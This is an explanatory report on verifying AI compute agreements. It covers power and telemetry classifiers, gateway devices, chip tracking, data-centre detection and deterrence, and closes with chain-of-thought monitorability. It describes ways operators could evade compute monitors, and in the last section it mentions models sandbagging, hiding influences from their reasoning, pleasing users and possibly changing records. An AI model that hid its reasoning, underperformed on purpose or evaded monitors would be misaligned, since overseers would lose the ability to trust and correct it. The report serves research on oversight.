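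Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres. The probe measures the current's magnetic field, so nobody has to cut a cable or install software. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its power draw dips briefly. A classifier trained on recordings from the probe distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

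Chips also have built-in counters for things like power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another. The counters come with every recent Nvidia chip, and reading them doesn't slow the work down. However, the operator's own software reports the readings, so an outside verifier would need extra hardware to guarantee they are genuine. This is less of a problem for a cloud company checking on customers who rent its chips, because the company controls the machines that collect the readings.

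Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a method that Scher and Thiergart described. The verifier records what the declared work looks like and flags anything different.

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's supply, 2 or more readings a second | A simulated data centre | Detected at least 96% of openly run training, with 1% false positives |
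| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables, 10 million readings a second | One H200, with 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip, 1 reading a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else |
| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cables, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 running one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings of undeclared training |

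These figures are less reassuring at the scale of a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that weren't training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips in a data centre where all 100,000 were doing permitted work. When operators disguised their training, the detection rate in some of these studies fell below 50%, though the disguise usually made training slower or less efficient.

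Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. At that rate, 100,000 probes would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would set off thousands of probes at once, so the verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

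An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may or may not be training. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions instead of an immediate finding of guilt. The approach works only if the operator declares everything and the verifier records all of it. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. When the recordings came from a single day, the monitor falsely flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A commercial data centre that often changes its models might need new recordings each time.

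That kind of failure is at least obvious, but with a different faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. A verifier would have to supervise the recordings and regularly run some training of its own to check that the alarm goes off.

### From the kind of work to the amount

Compute accounting also requires an estimate of how much work the chips did, and power use is a poor guide to this. The energy a chip uses for one calculation depends on the number format and even on the numbers it multiplies, which a power meter cannot measure.

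Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power reading would not rule out. Using measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip, they put the worst case at 1.16 times the chip's capacity for the kind of work the operator had declared, so the reading alone might rule out almost nothing. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

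If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under controlled conditions, and the operator's use of the chips was restricted further, the worst case fell to 0.059. The re-run shows how much energy the declared work should have needed, which leaves much less energy use unexplained. But if this result for one type of chip also holds across a data centre with 100,000 chips, 5.9% is still equivalent to 5,900 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale computing, so 5,900 chips would be enough.

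Kimpson and colleagues studied only power. They mention that a verifier could place antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the chips, but leave these for later work. More revealing sensors would not suit every operator, because they could expose the design of its AI models. Other researchers have worked out model designs from a chip's magnetic field.

### Re-running a sample of the work

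Re-running means repeating a declared job and checking that it gives the declared result. For inference, the verifier needs the model, the prompts and the settings. For training, the operator could save copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier could repeat the training between two of those copies.

A match is strong evidence that the operator described that job truthfully, but it doesn't show what else the chips did. The verifier therefore also has to estimate how many chip-hours each job should have taken. Otherwise an operator could hide other work by overstating the chip-hours used by declared jobs, and the total would still add up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this kind of estimate as an unsolved research problem, along with tests for code and data made up to pass a re-run.

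The operator doesn't have to change its chips, but somebody has to build a separate computing facility for the re-runs. The operator must be confident that its models and customers' data won't leak from the facility, and the verifier must be confident that the operator can't rig the results. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The facility would also need software that gives exactly repeatable results, and that software is still being developed.

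### Network traffic

Data passing between chips could reveal more about a job than power use does. During training, chips exchange gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the model's parameters. A network tap on the cables between chips could copy this traffic, and software could then compare it with the declared work.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of commercial network taps to record precisely when trades occur. Analysing the traffic is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as an open problem how to show, from the data exchanged between chips, that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. The paper says the strongest versions of this approach would probably require redesigned hardware around the chips, although simpler ones could work with existing equipment.

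Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler approach, limiting how much data can pass through the network. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text of users' requests and the model's answers, but not the gradients of a large training run spread across many such groups.

Training exchanges far more data than inference sends out. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes including packaging, as in the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues. The 128 chips then send out about 51 megabytes a second. One set of gradients for a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take about 11 hours to send at that rate. A large training run normally exchanges a set of gradients every second or so.

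With a limit like this, the verifier only has to check that the cables and their speed limits stay in place. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, and the verifier wouldn't need to see any of the operator's code. But the method becomes less reliable as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips, a trend Scher and Thiergart consider one of the main difficulties for verification in general. The limit could also slow down an operator that spreads one model over more than 128 chips to serve its users.

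### The gateway device, step by step

Taps on the cables leaving the building handle much less data than taps between chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway device for these cables. The device would make it hard to get a hidden job's results out of the building without leaving a record, though it would not prevent the job from running.

Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a server near the entrance decrypts it. The device sits between that server and the data centre's internal network, where it can process readable data. Answers from the AI chips also pass through the device before the server encrypts them. Every outside connection needs to pass through such a device, so a large data centre would probably have many.

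Each packet is a small unit of data that carries a label with its destination. The sender can choose some parts of the label freely, so the device first replaces those parts with random values. To generate these values, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number before learning the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. This leaves very little room for hidden messages in the labels or the timing.

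Next, the device hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the prompts or answers at this stage.

The operator might still worry that the device leaks secrets along with the hashes, and the verifier might worry that the operator has altered the hashes. Optical splitters address both concerns. A splitter is a simple component that divides the light in a fibre, sending an identical copy of the signal down a second fibre. With one on the line to the verifier, the operator can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier has its own splitter just after the last equipment the operator controls, and can use it to confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

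A splitter has no processor or software. The design pairs the splitters with optical isolators, which let light pass in one direction only, so a side that watches the line can't interfere with it. Each side can therefore supply some of the equipment without having to trust the other's. The design also avoids the problem of proving that a chip was made without hidden flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique can assure two rivals of this if one of them is able to plant such a flaw.

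The verifier can later challenge the operator by picking any hash it has received. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two users' prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this in a table, so when the verifier picks that hash, the operator knows which two prompts and answers to retrieve.

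The operator sends them to the secure facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the old one, the operator has accounted for that piece of traffic. The verifier receives the outcome but doesn't see the text.

The re-runs take little computation. The 3,200 random challenges that would probably expose misreporting of 0.1% of records total 480,000 tokens, at 150 tokens each. One chip producing 2,000 tokens a second would generate those in four minutes. The facility doing the re-runs would also have to process the prompts and reproduce the conditions of the original run, but it could be tiny compared with the data centre. The operator has a larger job, because it must keep every record the verifier might ask for.

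Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while their example data centre would send out 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The gap comes more from the simulation than from the design, since other engineers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and a site could use many devices in parallel. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs a hardware demonstration and attempts by security specialists to break it.

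The design also assumes that data cannot leave the building any other way, so a single unmonitored transmitter or a person carrying out a hard drive would defeat it. Model outputs could still carry some hidden data past the device, although re-running the computation with exactly repeatable results would greatly reduce the amount.

### Securing the chips and the building

The chip could provide more complete evidence than any device outside it. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some also support Confidential Computing, which isolates a job from the rest of the machine and can issue a signed statement of what code is running. A verifier could use these features to make each chip keep a protected log of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates this as the most transparent method and suggests it could eventually leave the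 smallest margin of error.

It also depends more than the other methods on trusting whoever designed and made the chip. Chips whose security proves too weak may need replacing, which would be very expensive across a whole data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A compromise is to put a second, secure processor next to each AI chip, an approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, which made it one of the more promising options they considered.

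An added processor or sensor is useful only if the operator can't remove it or interfere with it. Tamper-evident enclosures are sealed cases that show whether anyone has opened them, and some also destroy the chip if they detect tampering. The enclosures protect the equipment that measures the computation, but don't measure it themselves. One company is developing enclosures for AI hardware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists designing and manufacturing suitable ones as an open task.

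Ordinary repairs would complicate the use of these enclosures. Meta's records from training Llama 3 imply about one unexpected failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. Not all of them would require opening a case, but inspectors might have to supervise dozens of repairs a day. An enclosure that reacted to a false alarm could also destroy a working chip.

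Inspections and cameras are the most mature technology on the list. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and install cameras to confirm that nobody removes any. This requires no change to the chips, and Scher and Thiergart think it could start immediately if governments allowed access. Cameras can't show what a chip is computing, but an accurate chip count gives the total number of chip-hours available, which is the starting figure for compute accounting. Cameras can also help confirm that nobody has bypassed a gateway device or moved a power probe. These measures don't cover chips at undeclared sites.

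### Six layers and the reason for combining them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines these technologies with evidence from people in six layers. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, but it has not been through formal peer review. The layers are:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, along with analysis of the traffic;
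- analog sensors such as power meters, along with re-runs of declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

In principle, each layer could reveal a violation by itself if states fully developed it. All the layers have weaknesses, but mostly different ones. For instance, a flaw planted in a chip might falsify the chip's log without changing what a meter on the power cable records or what an engineer tells an inspector.

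Suppose each layer has a 20% chance of missing a violation. If three layers fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share one weakness and always fail together, the chance is still 20%, and the two extra layers add expense without improving detection.

The paper calls its layers "largely independent", but network taps and analog sensors both rely on a trusted facility to analyse what they collect. If an operator could manipulate that facility, two of the three technical layers would fail at once. Combining the layers would therefore work better if their facilities used different equipment and suppliers.

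The three layers that rely on people are the easiest to set up, since they need no new technology. A large project also involves many staff, any of whom might talk. However, the paper describes the effectiveness of these layers as unclear. A violation that requires only a few loyal people is much less likely to produce a whistleblower, and intelligence findings can be hard for other countries to check. The technical layers could provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty, but according to the paper, determined states will probably be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress.

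Scher and Thiergart organise their report around what states might want to verify: where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether tests of a model are authentic. They cover many of the same technologies and also value whistleblowers and interviews, but they put more weight on physical access. They say most of the technical methods need years of research, but inspectors in the building can often substitute for those that aren't ready. They therefore think countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice.

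They also doubted in 2024 that a verifier could classify a hostile state's workloads from power use alone, though they thought it more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. Experiments since then suggest that recognising ordinary training on a single chip, the easier part of the task, is quite achievable. The experiments give less reason to revise the doubts about a hostile state, because the most successful test required the verifier to record the declared work on the same chip beforehand, and nobody has published a test on a real data centre with thousands of chips.

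## Can AI computing outside known data centres be found?

Power meters, network taps and gateway devices are useful only at sites the verifier knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats ruling out hidden data centres and large collections of chips spread across many sites as a separate task. The verifier can look for the buildings or track the chips from the factory to their final location.

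### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories in satellite images. Cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, backup generators stand in rows beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better show how many fans each cooling unit has.

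Public records fill some of the gaps. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US site normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the generators' number and capacity. Epoch AI also uses company statements and sometimes thermal drone images, which help show whether a site is running.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. It uses a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate from these details how much heat the equipment can remove. It then subtracts a share for lights and power supplies, which leaves the power available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 MW.

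Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 300 MW, the true figure is probably between 214 and 420 MW. That is precise enough to tell a giant site from a medium one. The error may be larger at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference values it used to check the model. Misidentifying equipment can also cause a large error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

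Epoch AI's database now covers 99 sites totalling 15.7 gigawatts of computing power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing without being hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that it could lack many sites below 100 MW. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

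The method has also worked in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, based partly on satellite images and the site's cooling equipment. But Huawei had disclosed information about the site. A government hiding a data centre would publish no permits and might choose a less recognisable building. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still classes satellite images as a less robust supplement to its six layers of verification.

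### Where the trail fades

A site with 200,000 chips that draws about 300 MW uses 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including each chip's share of the equipment around it. The table applies that rate to smaller sites.

| AI chips | Power | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 300 MW | Large cooling plant, rows of generators and a substation |
| 67,000 | 100 MW | The same features, but Epoch AI's coverage is weaker below this size |
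| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | A power demand like that of a factory |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | A power demand like that of a hospital or large office building |
| 16 | 24 kW | Nothing visible from outside |

An electricity company might still notice a site with 1,000 chips, because a training run's demand doesn't fall at night as a hospital's does. A government could require its own electricity companies to report customers with that pattern, but a foreign rival would have no access to this information.

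More efficient chips make a given amount of computing harder to find because they use less electricity. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, or 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. Huawei's site needs about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. A country limited to less efficient chips therefore has more electricity use to hide for the same amount of computing.

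A thousand chips are few by the standards of frontier training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100s, 2,500 times as many. But 1,000 H100s could still perform more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at a third of that speed for a year would perform about 2 × 10²⁵.

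Chips can also run a finished model instead of training a new one. Cankaya and colleagues assumed that each chip in their example data centre would produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce 2 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second. An observer who couldn't tell the building from a hospital wouldn't know the agents were there.

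### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also try to combine many small sites into one large training run. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips exchange gradients about once a second. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, each exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds, so chips at distant sites would be idle nearly all the time.

Each site could instead train its own copy of the model for a while, then share only the accumulated changes. If the sites did this every 500 steps, or about every eight minutes, the same line could carry the data in time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse than one trained on the same number of chips in one place. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and send back the results.

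Scher and Thiergart expected such advances to let many data centres act as one. Their example was groups of 5,000 chips jointly carrying out a large run, and they concluded that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips and draw 150 MW in total, but only 7.5 MW at each site.

There is little evidence that frontier models can be trained well across many sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese test network that links 40 cities and claims it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. But Introl is a vendor's blog, and a network's efficiency is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would train across it. The network also uses about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so it is a poor example for a secret project. A developer using 20 or 100 sites would need a building, a power connection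 and staff at each, which would give intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more chances to expose the project.

### Older chips and released models

Tracking every chip made from now on would miss older chips, which remain useful for years after newer ones replace them. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers have converted gaming chips to run AI. Epoch AI's conversion rates imply that about 3,200 A100s could replace 1,000 H100s. They would use nearly twice as much electricity as the H100s, but still only as much as an ordinary large building.

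Running a released model takes even less hardware because its developer has already trained it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 1.6 terabytes of memory. Two servers with eight H200 chips each have about 2.3 terabytes in total and would draw around 24 kW, about as much as eight electric kettles. The much smaller Gemma-4 can fit on a single high-end gaming chip.

No method for finding data centres will find people who run private copies of released models, and those copies don't send records to the developer's monitors. These users don't need American chips either. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. Overseers have to do most of their work before a model's release, or watch for harm afterwards.

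Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 1,200 four years later, and the site's power demand would fall from 150 MW to less than 2 MW. An agreement that covered only sites above a fixed size would gradually stop covering the abilities it was meant to control.

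The same progress also makes large sites more productive. As long as more computing produces better models, the most capable ones will probably still come from the largest sites, where hundreds of thousands of chips are hard to conceal. Monitoring those sites lets governments follow the most advanced AI development and gives them some time to prepare before similar abilities spread to smaller sites, but it does not let them control those abilities indefinitely.

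### Counting the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier can count the chips at the factory and then try to account for each one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a central registry to support this. It could list each chip's owner and approved location, and the owner would have to report any sale or move.

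US export controls test how well authorities can track chips today. The United States has banned sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%, which is a main reason for the wide interval. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. The first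 method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI drew on the think tank's work, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be.

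Trade figures offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and the publicly alleged cases alone come to a little over 1%. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of controlled products, but court cases include only what prosecutors have found and charged.

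Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have reached China illegally. Running them would take roughly 0.5 to 1 gigawatt, as much as one of the world's largest data centres. Yet Epoch AI had to base its estimate on court documents and journalism, because a satellite image of a Chinese data centre doesn't show whether its chips arrived legally. In another case, Lava, an Israeli security firm, used software for monitoring chips' health to identify 32 banned B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but couldn't establish where they were.

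A registry might catch discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed, a large cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but when Nvidia counted the servers at the company's sites, they accounted for only about 86,000. Comparing the two figures revealed a possible shortfall of about 50,000 chips, but didn't show where any missing chips had gone.

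A registry of American chips also leaves out the chips China makes for itself. China's production is limited for now, mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. American chips are therefore worth tracking, but 11% of Nvidia's output would still be a large number of chips outside the registry.

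### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its registered location by timing its replies to messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures the round-trip time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away, since the signal has to cover the distance twice. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

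Slow networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign the number all lengthen the round trip, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A chip in Singapore that took 25 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 2,500 kilometres of the reference server, so the test couldn't confirm that it was in Singapore and someone might have to investigate. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply reduces these false alarms. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes using several reference servers around the world, which narrows the chip's possible location to the area within range of all of them.

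The precision needed also depends on how close the border is. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Even a small delay in signing or routing could make that impossible. This is a practical concern because C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips reached China through Vietnam, among other routes.

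IAPS concludes that this kind of check is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. It also considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. This shows that existing chips can run the check, but not how many false alarms it would produce across hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary data centres.

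Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the chip's secret key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A chip can also fail to reply. If a regulator had a million exported chips on its registry and 2% did not reply on a given day because of repairs, storage or network faults, it would have to account for 20,000 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US agency that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources, so it would need to concentrate on large groups of chips that stopped replying at the same time.

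Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled through an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about context is stronger, because better timing can't show who is renting a chip or what it computes. That takes sensors and records at the site.

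### Laws and products in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

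On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to CafeF's Vietnamese news report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, the software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay. Before the readings go to Nvidia, each chip signs them with its digital certificate from the factory. Nvidia and US inspectors can then check whether the chips are still at the data centre named on the export licence.

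This evidence weakens the claim that tracking is technically infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. But it covers only one group of customers, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in persuading Congress that it can police its own sales.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the act had changed little but was not yet law. The act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

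*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version of the Act a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman has no legal training, but makes the sound practical point that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring, so that nobody can prepare for them. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already installed in a foreign server room would therefore remain untracked until somebody moved it, and chips that stayed in the United States would not be covered.

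### Could rivals see enough to deter each other?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on what states can observe of each other's AI projects without any agreement. If one state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, its rivals would sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage states from trying, but it works only if rivals can recognise such a project in time.

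In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that states can track their rivals' AI progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed far less infrastructure than American frontier models and surprised senior US officials. Progress could also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and would be spread over many laboratories. Closer spying is risky because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may treat the operation as an attack.

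Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that states need to distinguish threatening projects from data centres that only serve consumers. They suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development needs less computing or fewer central sites. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Satellites can follow the construction of a giant data centre, which can take up to two years, so a rival gets a long warning that someone is acquiring the capacity for a very large training run. This supports part of the case for deterrence, but a company can switch an existing site from answering users to training a new model without changing anything on the roof. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often can't establish who uses a data centre or how much of it they use.

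This uncertainty matters more for deterrence than for an agreement. Under an agreement, an inspector who sees an unexplained data centre can ask to visit it, but a state relying on deterrence has to decide from the evidence it already has whether to sabotage the site. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Missing a real advance could be as serious. R1 is a mild example because DeepSeek published the model, whereas a government seeking a decisive advantage would probably keep its breakthrough secret.

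## Do more sensors and records help when the watched system is more capable?

A state watching a rival's AI projects has to infer their capabilities from buildings and chips. A developer can read everything its own system writes, but that record may become less informative as the system improves, because more capable models can do more work without writing their reasoning down and may be able to change the records. More storage and monitors don't solve either problem by themselves.

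### What a chain of thought reveals

A log of actions would show the bank's agent opening the wrong customer's file, but its chain of thought might show whether it confused two names or was looking for something. Chain-of-thought evidence is most valuable when misconduct looks the same as an honest mistake. For example, an agent might do badly on a safety test because it lacks the ability or because it is holding back (sandbagging), and its actions could be identical in both cases.

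*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model needs to write when a problem takes more steps than it can compute before producing its next token. This need is more reassuring to an overseer than a tendency, which the next round of training could change. But the need shrinks as models learn to solve harder problems without writing.

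OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Its 13 evaluations are of three types. In intervention tests, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the problem can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats.

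*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it passes. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and passes 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it passes nothing.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they reasoned more themselves, and in one comparison they improved faster if they could read the chain of thought. More monitoring therefore helps more when the record is informative.

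Monitors did very badly, however, on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user. Other researchers had already found that models often leave influences out of their chains of thought. According to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it, so some of those chains of thought may have been more faithful than they looked.

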